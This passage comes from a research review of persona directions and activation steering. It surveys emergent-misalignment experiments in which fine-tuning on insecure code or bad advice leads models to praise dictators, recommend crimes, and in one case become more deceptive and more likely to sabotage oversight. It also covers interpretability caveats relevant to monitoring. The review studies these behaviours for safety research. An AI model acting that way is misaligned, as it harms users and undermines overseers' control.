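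Steering against a vector also may not produce the opposite of the trait it is named for. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), steering a model against the sycophancy vector raised the rate of warranted pushback against users only from 16% to 20%. Steering with a direction built from examples of constructive pushback raised it to 39%, but unwarranted pushback also rose from 1% to 5%.

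A trait name is therefore best treated as a hypothesis about what the vector does. To test it, researchers need to compare the vector with random ones, try it on new tasks, look at decisions as well as wording, and measure behaviour that the name doesn't cover. How well the name fits can depend on how they use the vector. When Tang and colleagues subtracted the hallucination vector while running the original models, hallucination fell below 6% in all three, although Llama's answers lost much of their coherence. The name fits that use reasonably well, at least in the two Qwen models. In preventative steering, however, the same vector did much more to preserve refusal than to prevent hallucination.

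## Does removing or adding a persona direction change misaligned behaviour?

Researchers now test persona directions mainly on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. Removing a direction for a harmful character often makes such a model behave much better, and adding one to an ordinary model can make it behave badly. Researchers disagree about whether the same direction is involved regardless of which data caused the misalignment.

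### From insecure code to broad misalignment

Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. In each example, a user asks for ordinary programming help and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw it doesn't mention. The resulting model praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to programming. It gave misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions and in 6% on a wider set of 48 questions fixed in advance.

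In another version of the experiment, the user asked for the same flawed code for a security course, and most of the broad misalignment disappeared. The misalignment therefore depended on the apparent intention behind the code, not only on its flaws.

Most later experiments use three datasets from Turner and colleagues (2025), which contain bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous recommendations for extreme sports. A judge model usually rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, so garbled text doesn't count.

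Rates of misaligned behaviour are hard to compare across studies because they depend on the questions, the judge and the thresholds, as Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. Across 8 models and 13 datasets, they also found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways. Comparisons within one study are more reliable.

### One direction from a misaligned model

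Soligo and colleagues (2025) looked for a direction linked to misalignment by subtracting a misaligned model's mean activations on acceptable answers from those on harmful ones. Ablating this direction at every layer while the model ran cut misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%, and ablating it at layer 24 alone cut them to 4%. Ablating the same direction also removed 90% and 78% of the misaligned answers from two models fine-tuned on other data with other settings. Directions extracted separately for different datasets had cosine similarities above 0.8 in all but four layers.

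These models were all fine-tuned from the same chat model, on similar kinds of bad advice. The direction came from a model that was already misaligned, so the experiment couldn't show whether the direction had played any part in the original chat model. Soligo and colleagues hypothesised that it had, and acknowledged that the full representation might have more than one dimension.

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, traced the similarity to attention heads, several of which work in parallel in each layer of the network. They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, separately on each of the three advice datasets, then ranked its heads by how far each one moved the original model's activations towards the misalignment direction. Three of the top five heads were the same in all three fine-tuned models.

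They next replaced the output of each model's top five heads with the output that the original model would have produced.

| Misaligned answers | Medical | Financial | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| No replacement | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Top five heads replaced | 22.9% | 12.5% | 11.1% |
| Random heads in the same layers replaced | 33.5% | 55.3% | 42.6% |

The test used only nine prompts, but the chosen heads did better than all ten random sets in each model. The models share something beyond similar averages, at least when they are all trained on bad advice. Haseeb and Tahir did not test a model trained on code.

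### OpenAI's persona features

At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, started from GPT-4o and did not decide in advance which trait to look for. They used a sparse autoencoder, the kind of tool that also produced the features in Anthropic's steering experiments. It is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large stock of directions:

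h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here b is a constant, each d is a direction, called a feature, and each f measures how active that feature is. Training favours accurate reconstructions in which nearly all the f values are zero. Because only a few features are active at once, many correspond to something a person can recognise. OpenAI's autoencoder learned 2.1 million features from GPT-4o's activations on pretraining text.

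The search for features behind misalignment had four steps:

1. Run the model before and after fine-tuning on 44 prompts that might bring out bad behaviour, and calculate how much more active each feature has become.
2. Keep the 1,000 most promising features by this measure.
3. Add each one to the original GPT-4o, and keep the ten that cause the most misalignment while leaving at least 90% of answers coherent.
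4. Read the texts that activate these ten most strongly to work out what they represent.

Of the ten features, the one with the strongest effect was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and the researchers named it "toxic persona". Several of the others responded to sarcasm or satire. Adding these features made GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting them made misaligned versions behave better. The subtraction results are more independent evidence, because the researchers had selected the features based on the effects of adding them.

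The toxic persona feature also perfectly separated the misaligned fine-tuned models from the aligned ones in the study. It became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. Measurable misalignment appeared with 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code.

If the feature becomes more active in a model that still scores zero for misalignment, this could be an early sign of a bad disposition, or the model may represent the character without acting on it. One result favours the first explanation. A model trained to cheat on programming tasks scored 0% on the 44 prompts of the main misalignment test, although the feature was more active than before. Other tests found what those prompts had missed: the model had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

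Several features seem to affect misaligned behaviour, each in a different way. Adding the toxic persona feature led to more recommendations of illegal acts but not to more factual errors. Adding a sarcasm feature did increase factual errors. Different training sets produced different mixtures of bad behaviour, and no single feature reproduced any of them.

Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned many characters in pretraining, some of them malicious, and that fine-tuning can easily make bad answers more likely by strengthening a malicious one, which also strengthens that character's other habits. Later work by Soligo and colleagues fits this account. According to *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026), they found that a model can learn the narrow bad behaviour alone, but only with an added penalty during training, and that the broad version is more stable and efficient.

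### A subspace from before fine-tuning

If fine-tuning strengthens a character that the model already represents, researchers should be able to find the relevant directions before any fine-tuning on bad examples. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, attempted this with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model. The procedure was:

1. Have the model answer a question under a neutral instruction, and keep the text of the answer.
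2. Have the model read that answer twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and harmful and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful and helpful.
3. Average the activations over the answer's tokens in each reading, and subtract the careful average from the reckless one.
4. Repeat with 12 questions on a subject, and find the four directions that best capture the differences.

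The standard persona-vector method compares answers with different content. Here, the answer has the same wording both times, so the difference must come from how the prompt describes the speaker.

Nadaf extracted a four-dimensional persona subspace for each of four subjects: medicine, finance, sports and code. On a scale where 0 means two subspaces are at right angles and 1 means they are identical, their average overlap was 0.513, against 0.00078 for random subspaces. Subspaces for writing style, such as formal against casual, overlapped even more across subjects (0.801), so a high overlap isn't enough to conclude that the model represents a persona. But the shared persona subspace was mostly separate from the shared style subspace, with an overlap of 0.182.

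### Removing the subspace and adding it

For the main experiment, Nadaf built persona subspaces of up to four dimensions at each of three layers and saved them before any training runs. While the model was learning from risky financial advice, Nadaf removed the part of every activation that lay in these subspaces. The finished model then answered the test questions without this edit. In a separate experiment, Nadaf applied the edit only to a model that was already misaligned.

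| Removed from the activations | Misaligned answers: removed during fine-tuning | Misaligned answers: removed from a finished misaligned model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.7% | 27.9% |
| Persona subspace | 0.0% | 17.7% |
| Random subspace of equal size | 27.5% | 28.2% |

The 0.0% is the new model's rate without intervention, because the edit was off during testing. This result held across three training runs and 83 groups of related questions. When Nadaf used the sports advice instead, the edit cut the rate from 25.9% to 0.0%. The effect lasted through a second pass over the training data, with a rate of 0.024%, compared with 25.3% without the edit.

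Removing the subspace from an already misaligned model eliminated only about a third of the misaligned answers. The model may also have learned to misbehave in ways that don't depend on the subspace, or an edit at three layers may be too weak. Soligo and colleagues achieved a much larger reduction, but they took their direction from a misaligned model and removed it at every layer.

The persona subspace partly overlaps with the Assistant axis described earlier, so the edit might have worked by disrupting the model's default character. Nadaf removed the shared part from the subspace and repeated the training, and the misalignment rate was still 0.0%. Removing any other heavily used subspace might also have prevented the misalignment. The random control doesn't rule this out, because a random subspace of equal size normally contains much less of an activation than the persona subspace does.

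Nadaf then added the subspace's main direction to the original chat model's activations at each of the three layers, scaled to a fraction of the typical activation length at that layer.

| Strength | Misaligned answers, persona direction | Misaligned answers, random direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.0% | 0% |
| 0.15 | 0.3% | 0% |
| 0.20 | 5.6% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 19.8% | 0% |
| 0.30 | 45.4% | 0% |

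At least 98% of the answers remained coherent up to a steering strength of 0.30, but fewer than 5% did at 0.50. The original model gave no misaligned answers to the main test questions without steering, so the 45.4% shows what steering can make it do, not what it was disposed to do. Averaging over individual answers, and including those close to the subject of the bad advice, raises the figure to 58.3% for the same text.

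### The narrow behaviour disappears too

Nadaf wanted to prevent the broad misalignment while still letting the model learn the narrow behaviour in its training data, and required that behaviour to be almost fully retained. Instead, the share of finance questions that the model answered in the reckless style of that data fell from 90.2% to 0%.

Part of this result comes from the measurement, because the same alignment score determined both figures. An edit that makes every answer more careful will lower both. Giving reckless financial advice is also an example of the harmful character that the subspace represents, so it may be impossible to remove one and keep the other. The new model may also be unable to represent bad characters at all. Nadaf did not test whether it could still write a convincing villain, or measure its general abilities.

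Nadaf reports that Drake and Eberstadt's *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) had more success with insecure code. Removing a persona direction throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 4.75% to 1.6%, while removing a random direction cut them only to 4.4%. The model kept the narrow coding skill. Writing flawed code may depend less on a harmful persona than giving reckless advice does, which would make the skill easier to separate from the persona.

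### Editing the weights

Removing a direction from activations is inconvenient, so a developer would rather edit the weights. Nadaf tried this during training by blocking updates to certain weights along the persona subspace. The rate of misaligned answers was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% when the same weights could change in any direction.

Three edits to models after training also failed. One subtracted the persona component from fine-tuning's change to the weights, but this component was only 0.3% of that change. Another removed the persona subspace from what the weights could write into the residual stream. Nadaf then steered the edited model along the persona direction, and it shifted towards misaligned answers at a strength of 0.15, the same as before the edit. When Nadaf extracted the subspace again, about 97% of it lay inside the space that the edit was meant to clear.

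Fine-tuning can shift activations along one direction by changing weights along quite different directions, because later layers transform what earlier layers output. Soligo and colleagues found a sign of this in one of their models, where the misalignment direction in the activations had a cosine similarity of only 0.04 with the direction of the weight change.

The failures don't rule out weight editing in general. All three edits translated the persona subspace into weights in the same way, and Nadaf judged them by the probabilities the model assigned to prepared answers, without having the model generate its own. Nadaf also hasn't tried editing the weights after training along the directions that fine-tuning changes most.

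### Steering away can make things worse

Subtracting a persona direction during training can increase misaligned behaviour instead of reducing it. Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on bad medical advice while steering it away from the persona direction. Misaligned answers rose from about 24% to about 50% in three training runs, whereas steering with random directions left them between 15.5% and 19.4%.

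The arithmetic of preventative steering shows how this could happen. In the earlier example, the model starts with a projection of 2 and needs 6 to imitate the training data. If researchers subtract 3 during training, fine-tuning has to raise the model's own projection by 7 to reach 6. Once the subtraction stops, the projection is 9, so the model has more of the trait than ordinary fine-tuning would have given it. Nadaf's edit holds the projection at zero throughout, so raising it would not help the model fit the training data.

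### Directions that do not match

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute that there is a shared misalignment direction. They followed the method of Soligo and colleagues but used more varied training data. One dataset contained insecure code, and another contained unpopular but harmless tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on such tastes can also cause emergent misalignment. They also rewrote some of the advice as Python functions that returned the bad answers.

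| Base model | Training data compared | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

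The results agree with those of Soligo and colleagues only for datasets written as advice or ordinary conversation, where the similarities are high. Format accounts for some of the difference, since rewriting the same medical advice as code lowered the similarity to 0.46. Changing the format without changing the content also reduced misaligned behaviour by an average of 52.5%.

A direction taken from a model trained on code may partly represent writing code. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that models from four families often answered ordinary questions with code after training on insecure code. The paper measured this behaviour rather than harmful answers, so its direction may not represent malice, even though the direction separated the two kinds of activation with 99.6% accuracy.

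Li and colleagues also tested whether ablating one dataset's direction could reduce misalignment in a model trained on another. After training on bad medical advice, Olmo gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Ablating that model's own direction lowered the rate to 1.30%, but ablating the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.28%. A developer who assumed that one misalignment direction works for every model could therefore make a model considerably more misaligned.

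The rise doesn't show that the code direction is unrelated to harm in the medical model, because a projection of zero may not be neutral. For example, if positive values on the code direction mean misaligned and the medical model's activations average −3, ablation would push them 3 units towards misalignment. Li and colleagues could test this by setting the projection to its usual value in the original chat model instead of zero. They also didn't ablate a random direction for comparison, so the disturbance from ablating any direction could account for some of the rise.

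Drake and Eberstadt found a milder mismatch in Qwen2.5-32B. Ablating a medical model's own direction cut misaligned answers from 21.4% to 9.8%, but ablating the code direction did not remove the misalignment. They also found that ordinary cosine similarity can make two directions look more alike than they are, because activations vary far more along some directions than others. Whitening, the rescaling that LEACE uses, reduced the similarity between the financial and sports directions from 0.57 to 0.04.

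The code and medical directions had a whitened similarity of 0.27, the highest of the six pairs among the four datasets. The other five ranged from 0.03 to 0.12. Code directions from separate training runs had similarities of 0.75 to 0.84 with each other, so noise alone doesn't explain these low values. Drake and Eberstadt conclude that the directions share a component but are mostly specific to each dataset. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reached a similar conclusion for a related kind of misalignment, finding no single "evilness" vector across its datasets.

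### Harm near the training data

Li and colleagues propose that emergent misalignment spreads from the training data to similar prompts. They tested this with 822 real user prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. For each prompt, they measured the distance in the original model's activations between the prompt and the average of the training prompts:

distance = 1 − cosine similarity

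They then fine-tuned the model and had a judge score the harmfulness of its answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, prompts further from the training data led to less harmful answers, with an average correlation of −0.73. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was −0.07, so the pattern isn't simply due to some prompts being more likely to produce harmful answers.

Li and colleagues measured the correlation across groups of up to 20 prompts at similar distances, and it would probably be weaker for individual prompts. They also report the best layer for each model, though many other layers showed the same pattern. For the three advice datasets, nearby prompts tended to be more open-ended, which may leave more room for harmful answers. For insecure code, open-endedness wasn't strongly related to distance in this way, so it can't explain that result. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues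 (2026) likewise found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that activations from before fine-tuning could predict alignment scores afterwards.

Adding a few random tokens to the end of a question hardly alters its meaning, yet the average harmfulness of the answers to a single question typically varied by 52 to 74 points out of 100, depending on the model. Distance barely predicted these changes. A direction fitted to predict harmfulness scores did better, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75.

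Li and colleagues also compared fine-tuned models with ordinary models told to act evil. In the instructed models, distance had almost no correlation with harmfulness on average, from which they infer that emergent misalignment is not the adoption of a general evil persona. But the correlation varied widely between models. In Olmo, it was −0.66 for the evil instruction and −0.65 for fine-tuning, so the two were indistinguishable by this measure.

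A coding prompt can bring out misalignment that does not appear on ordinary questions, as one would expect if the behaviour is strongest near the training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, misalignment stayed below 0.4% on the standard questions. The same models gave misaligned answers when a system prompt set up a coding context, and did so more often if they had been trained on more insecure code. They were disposed to misbehave across coding prompts that the standard test did not include.

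### Do the findings conflict?

The studies use the word "direction" for the results of different comparisons.

| Study | What the researchers compared | Model that supplied the activations |
|---|---|---|
| Soligo and colleagues | Harmful and acceptable answers | A misaligned model |
| Wang and colleagues | Feature activity before and after fine-tuning | GPT-4o and its misaligned versions |
| Nadaf | The same answer from a reckless and a careful speaker | The chat model before fine-tuning |
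| Li and colleagues | Harmful and acceptable answers | A misaligned model for each dataset |
| Drake and Eberstadt | Harmful and acceptable answers, with whitening | A misaligned model for each dataset |

A direction extracted from harmful and acceptable answers can also pick up other differences between them, such as subject, style or the presence of code. Nadaf's method avoids this problem by keeping the words the same, but it finds how the model represents a description of a reckless speaker. It doesn't show which directions a model uses after training on bad examples. Nadaf included code among the four subjects used for extraction but tested removal during training only on financial and sports advice, so the experiment doesn't contradict the finding that code-trained models have a different direction.

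Two directions can also be at right angles and still belong to a shared subspace. Suppose medical training moves activations along (1, 0, 0) and code training along (0, 1, 0). Their cosine similarity is 0, and ablating one leaves the other untouched. But both lie in the plane of the first two coordinates, so removing that plane would remove both. The cosine similarity of −0.04 in Olmo rules out a single shared direction in that model, but not a shared subspace with several dimensions. Researchers could look for one by extracting a subspace from Olmo with Nadaf's method and measuring how much of the medical and code directions it contains.

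The distance results are also compatible with a persona that fine-tuning strengthens more for some prompts than for others. Nadaf's misaligned model gave no misaligned answers to some questions, while nearly half its answers to others were misaligned. But Li and colleagues' results do contradict the idea that a model switches to an evil character for every prompt.

Studies have found conflicting results for code. In GPT-4o, training on either bad advice or insecure code made the toxic persona feature more active, and subtracting features like it reduced misalignment in both kinds of model. In Olmo, the directions for medical advice and code had almost nothing in common. The fine-tuning method may matter as much as the model. Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code in two ways. Low-rank fine-tuning, which trains small matrices added to the original weights, moved activations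 towards the persona direction and produced misaligned answers 3.4% of the time. Full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, moved activations away from it and produced misaligned answers 0.3% of the time.

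## When does an intervention reveal what a model would do unaided?

In most of the experiments on hiring and misalignment, researchers edit a model and then draw conclusions about the unedited one. A simpler question, whether a model uses grammar to predict words, makes it easier to see how this inference can go wrong.

### Erasing a concept to see whether the model used it

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) introduced the erasure test that Kumar and colleagues later criticised. It used INLP to erase one grammatical property at a time from BERT's activations, just before the model predicts a word. As a control, it removed as many random directions as INLP had removed. Without any edit, BERT predicted the right word 94% of the time, partly because the word was visible in its input.

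| Property | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy, random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places, etc. | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

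A probe could identify the start of a phrase in BERT fairly well, yet erasing this information did not harm BERT's predictions. Across all six properties in the study, probe accuracy did not correlate with the damage from erasure. A property that is easy to read may therefore not affect the model's predictions, at least after the layer where it is erased. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers.

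The random control matters most for grammatical role. Erasing it lowered BERT's word-prediction accuracy by 87 percentage points, but INLP removed 738 of the model's 768 dimensions to do so, and removing 738 random dimensions lowered accuracy by 82 points. Elazar and colleagues conclude that BERT needs grammatical role to predict words, but only the 5-point difference is evidence for that. Even that difference disappeared when they hid the word BERT had to predict, as in its original training, with accuracy at 4.67% after either edit.

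A second control tested whether INLP had removed other information. Elazar and colleagues gave the model back the erased label and retrained the last step. Accuracy recovered fully for part of speech but reached only 74% for grammatical role, so erasing grammatical role had removed more than intended. Full recovery is weaker evidence that nothing else was removed, because retraining can also teach the model to work around other damage.

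### A blunt eraser overstates reliance

In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech experiment with a less destructive eraser. Erasing part of speech had only a mild effect until layer 8 of BERT and the largest effect at layer 11, but linear probes for part of speech work best in earlier layers. So the layer where a concept is easiest to read is a poor guide to where erasing it will matter.

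The layer at which the concept is erased may explain part of this. Later layers can rebuild the concept from nonlinear traces after an early erasure, but almost none of the network remains to do so after layer 11. A small effect from erasing at an early layer is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use the concept there.

Concept scrubbing makes such rebuilding harder. In the LLaMA 7B experiment described earlier, scrubbing part of speech raised the prediction loss by 1.04 bits per byte with LEACE and by 2.55 with the cruder eraser SAL. A researcher using only SAL would have concluded that the model relied on part of speech about two and a half times as much. The random control would not have exposed the error, because it left the loss unchanged, which made both results look specific to part of speech.

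Even LEACE's figure may be too high. Belrose and colleagues also tested four models from another family, Pythia, and in three of them scrubbing with LEACE raised the loss to between 2.79 and 3.57. Guessing tokens by their frequency alone would give a loss of 2.66. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information should do no worse than that, so the edit must have disrupted something else, perhaps by giving later layers activations unlike those in training.

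The control also probably moved the activations less than the real edit did, although it changed the same number of dimensions. In LLaMA 7B, 17 random dimensions contain on average about 0.4% of an activation's squared length, while the directions that carry part of speech probably contain much more. A stricter control would move the activations as far as the real edit does, but in random directions.

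### Steering at an unnatural size

Steering shows that a model will behave in a certain way if someone pushes its activations far enough. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, call a successful steering vector a control handle. Its success shows that the edit changes the model's output on the tested prompts, but not that the model normally uses that direction to represent the concept. They classified 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence.

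One way to test the stronger claim is to compare the size of the edit with the changes that ordinary prompts cause. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, did this for two tasks: putting verbs into the past tense with a Qwen model and translating English to Spanish with a Llama model. Each prompt gave ten worked examples and then a new word. In a second version, they shuffled the answers among the examples so that the prompt no longer demonstrated the task. They then added a steering vector for the task to the last token's activation at one layer and measured how much this favoured the right answer.

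For comparison, the researchers copied the last token's activations from the correct prompt into the shuffled one, at that layer and all later ones. This produced the right answer on all 64 test prompts. The steering vector achieved 54% of the same gain in Qwen and 82% in Llama, but it was 77 times as long as the typical difference between the two prompts' activations in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. When the researchers shrank it to that typical length, its effect fell to less than 2% in both models. Copying the correct prompt's activation at that layer alone also had almost no effect.

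The steering therefore didn't work by recreating the state the model reaches when it understands the task. In Qwen, three other vectors of the same length, including one for a different task, worked at least as well as the right one. A random vector had a weaker effect, at 17.5%. In Llama, only the right vector had much effect. Shih and colleagues chose settings where steering worked well. They edited one token at one layer, so an edit spread over many tokens and layers might not need to be as large.

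They also give an example where the model uses an edited value as it would use its own. They trained 7-billion-parameter models to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. Part of the state was a hidden bit (0 or 1) that depended on the order of the moves. They flipped this bit in the activations but left the text unchanged. If the model was computing from the bit, the next state it wrote should be the result of applying the next move to the flipped value. In the main model, this happened 80% of the time under one set of rules and 91% under another, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same rank. When they changed the next move, the answer changed to match.

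That last check is useful for persona vectors too. A vector that adds flattering phrases to every answer may only be pushing the model towards certain words. If the vector changes the model's estimate of what the user wants to hear, its effect should depend on the user's opinions. For example, the steered model should praise a tax cut to a user who supports it and criticise it to a user who opposes it.

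### One effect, many directions

Steering vectors also fail often, and failure is hard to interpret. According to *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026), early optimism about them faded after studies such as Tan et al. (2024), which found that success often depended more on the dataset used to build the vector than on the model. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* links success to how closely the differences between paired examples agree in direction. Suppose one pair differs by (2, 3) and another by (2, −3). Their average is (2, 0), which has a cosine similarity of only 0.55 with each. If steering along it fails, the cause may be a poor average, and the model could still have the tendency the researchers were looking for.

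Success leaves a different uncertainty, because many vectors can have the same effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, start from an approximation that holds for small edits. If J is the matrix that converts a small change in the activation into changes in the scores of possible next tokens, then

change in scores ≈ αJv

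If there is a nonzero vector v₀ that doesn't change the scores, so that Jv₀ = 0, then v + v₀ points in a different direction from v but changes the scores by the same amount. There are then infinitely many equally good steering vectors, and no test of the model's output can identify the true one.

This matters most when researchers also use the intervention vector for monitoring. Suppose a model's answers depend only on the first coordinate of its activations. Adding (1, 0) or (1, 1) then has the same effect on the answers. But the activation (1, 5) has a dot product of 1 with the first vector and 6 with the second, so a monitor built on the second could raise an alarm because of the second coordinate, which doesn't affect the answer.

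The experiments are less convincing than the algebra. Venkatesh and Kurapath took steering vectors for five traits, such as politeness, and added random vectors at right angles to them. Classifiers that scored the steered text for each trait found little difference. But adding a random vector of equal length shifted the next-token scores 85% to 105% as much as steering itself did in Qwen2.5-3B, and 54% to 84% as much in Llama 3.1 8B. The random vectors clearly changed the models' output in ways the classifiers didn't measure.

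Two sentiment vectors for Llama, built by different methods, pointed in partly opposed directions (cosine similarity of −0.54) but produced text with similar sentiment scores. This result is ambiguous, because the vectors may have produced the same behaviour in different ways, or neither may have changed the sentiment much.

Ambiguity can also arise when researchers build a vector. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) considers a model with more concepts than dimensions. If three concepts have the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), a difference of (1, 1) between two groups of prompts could come from the third concept alone or from the first two together. The paper shows that such mixtures can cause the same edit to have opposite effects in two cases that look identical from the difference vector.

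### An edit can open an unused pathway

An edit can even produce exactly the expected answer through a part of the network that is normally inactive. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a tiny network that copies its input. It turns an input x into the activation (x, 0, x) and computes

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

The output ignores the first coordinate. The second could affect it but is always 0, so only the third carries the signal.

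The activation for the input 1 is (1, 0, 1). If we replace its projection on (1, 1, 0)/√2 with that of the activation for the input 5, we get (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The network behaves as if its input had been 5, although the edit leaves the third coordinate, which normally carries the input, unchanged. The projections differ because the two activations differ in the first coordinate, which has no effect on the output. The edit adds part of that difference to the second coordinate, which no real input activates.

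Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. The model had to complete sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives something to someone, where the right answer is "Mary". The model relies partly on which name came first. To look for a direction that carries this information, the researchers used distributed alignment search, the method Nguyen and Tan used to find race subspaces. They then copied the projection onto that direction from a sentence with the names in the other order, which should make the model answer "John".

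| What the researchers copied | Reduction in the lead of "Mary" over "John" | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Direction inside layer 8's small network | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, minus the part that the layer's output ignores | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All activations inside that network | −8% | 0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, minus the part that key later components ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |
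| The whole residual stream at that point | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The first direction seems to encode the order of the names, but most of its effect depends on a part that has no influence by itself, and copying everything in that network does not help. The direction in the residual stream has neither problem.

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) objects to calling such findings illusions. It shows that the check also rejects the correct direction in the tiny network, which is the third coordinate alone, (0, 0, 1). That direction splits into a part that doesn't affect the output, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). An edit along the remainder changes the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the correct direction loses 80% of its effect. Wu and colleagues also point out that a direction that switches 4.2%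 of answers is closer to a failed search than to a misleading success.

The reply is right that the check can't prove on its own that a direction is misleading, but the original warning still applies to claims about dispositions. No input to the tiny network makes the second coordinate 2, so what the network does at that value can't explain what it does unaided. A simple safeguard is to see whether the edited activations resemble any that occur naturally.

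This problem is less likely to affect differences in means than directions found by searching for an effect on the output. In the tiny network, the activations for 1 and 5 differ by (4, 0, 4), which has no component along the unused coordinate. Makelov and colleagues also recommend working in the residual stream, where most of the persona and hiring edits are made. A very large steering vector could still activate later pathways that ordinary text does not.

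### Ablation can mislead in both directions

If removing a direction stops a behaviour, the behaviour depended on something that was removed. That could be the concept the direction is named after or something correlated with it, as with grammatical role in BERT. Removing a direction can therefore make a concept look more important than it is.

Ablating a component can also make it look less important than it is, because other parts of the network may compensate. Makelov and colleagues cite work by McGrath and colleagues (2023), who found components in language models that are normally inactive but take over when researchers ablate another component. Suppose one component adds 3 to the score of a biased answer, and a backup adds 2.5 only when the first is ablated. Ablating the first alone lowers the score by only 0.5, so a researcher might conclude that it hardly matters. Ablating both lowers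 the score by 3.

The backup makes little difference to someone who wants to know whether the model is biased, since the unedited model gives the biased answer either way. It matters to a developer who hopes to remove the bias, and to anyone who treats a failed ablation as proof that a direction plays no role. Joshi and colleagues note that a successful edit can show that one pathway is enough to change the output without showing that it is necessary or the only one. They endorse testing both whether restoring a component brings a behaviour back and whether disrupting the component removes it.

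### Tests for a claim about a disposition

Evidence for a disposition has to come from the unedited model. In the hiring experiments, for instance, swapping names changed the decisions before anyone edited an activation. Edits can then help show what the behaviour depends on. A claim that a model has a disposition and that a particular direction drives it combines the second and third claims set out at the start, and should pass several tests.

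In an invented case, a company uses a language model to review business plans and worries that it defers to confident writers. Researchers take 1,000 flawed plans and write a modest and a confident version of each, with the same content. They also build a "deference direction" from other text. The average projection onto this direction is 2 for the modest versions and 3.5 for the confident ones, and no version scores above 6. The researchers test two models, and these projections happen to be the same in both.

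| Flawed plans endorsed | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Modest, steered by 8 | 85% | 85% |
| Modest, random direction of the same length | 24% | 31% |
| Modest, no edit | 22% | 30% |
| Confident, no edit | 37% | 30% |
| Modest, steered by 1.5 | 35% | 30% |
| Confident, projection set back to the modest version's value | 24% | 30% |

Steering by 8 makes both models endorse most of the flawed plans, and a random vector of the same length does not. The effect is therefore specific to the direction in both models, but only Model A treats confident writers differently without an edit. A random control rules out general disturbance, but it doesn't show whether the effect reflects a disposition or only a capacity. Each edit also needs its own control. For the last row, the researchers would move the activations equally far along random directions and check that Model A still endorses about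 37% of the confident plans.

Natural variation along the direction should predict behaviour, and in Model A it does. Confident wording raises the projection by 1.5 and endorsements by 15 points. With 1,000 plans in each version, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 4 points. Steering the modest plans by 1.5 has nearly the same effect as confident wording, and setting the projection back removes 13 of the 15 points. This is good evidence that most of the effect passes through the direction or something that the edit changes along with it. Model B fails this test because confident wording also raises its projection by 1.5 but doesn't change its decisions. Steering by 8 took Model B well outside the range of any real plan.

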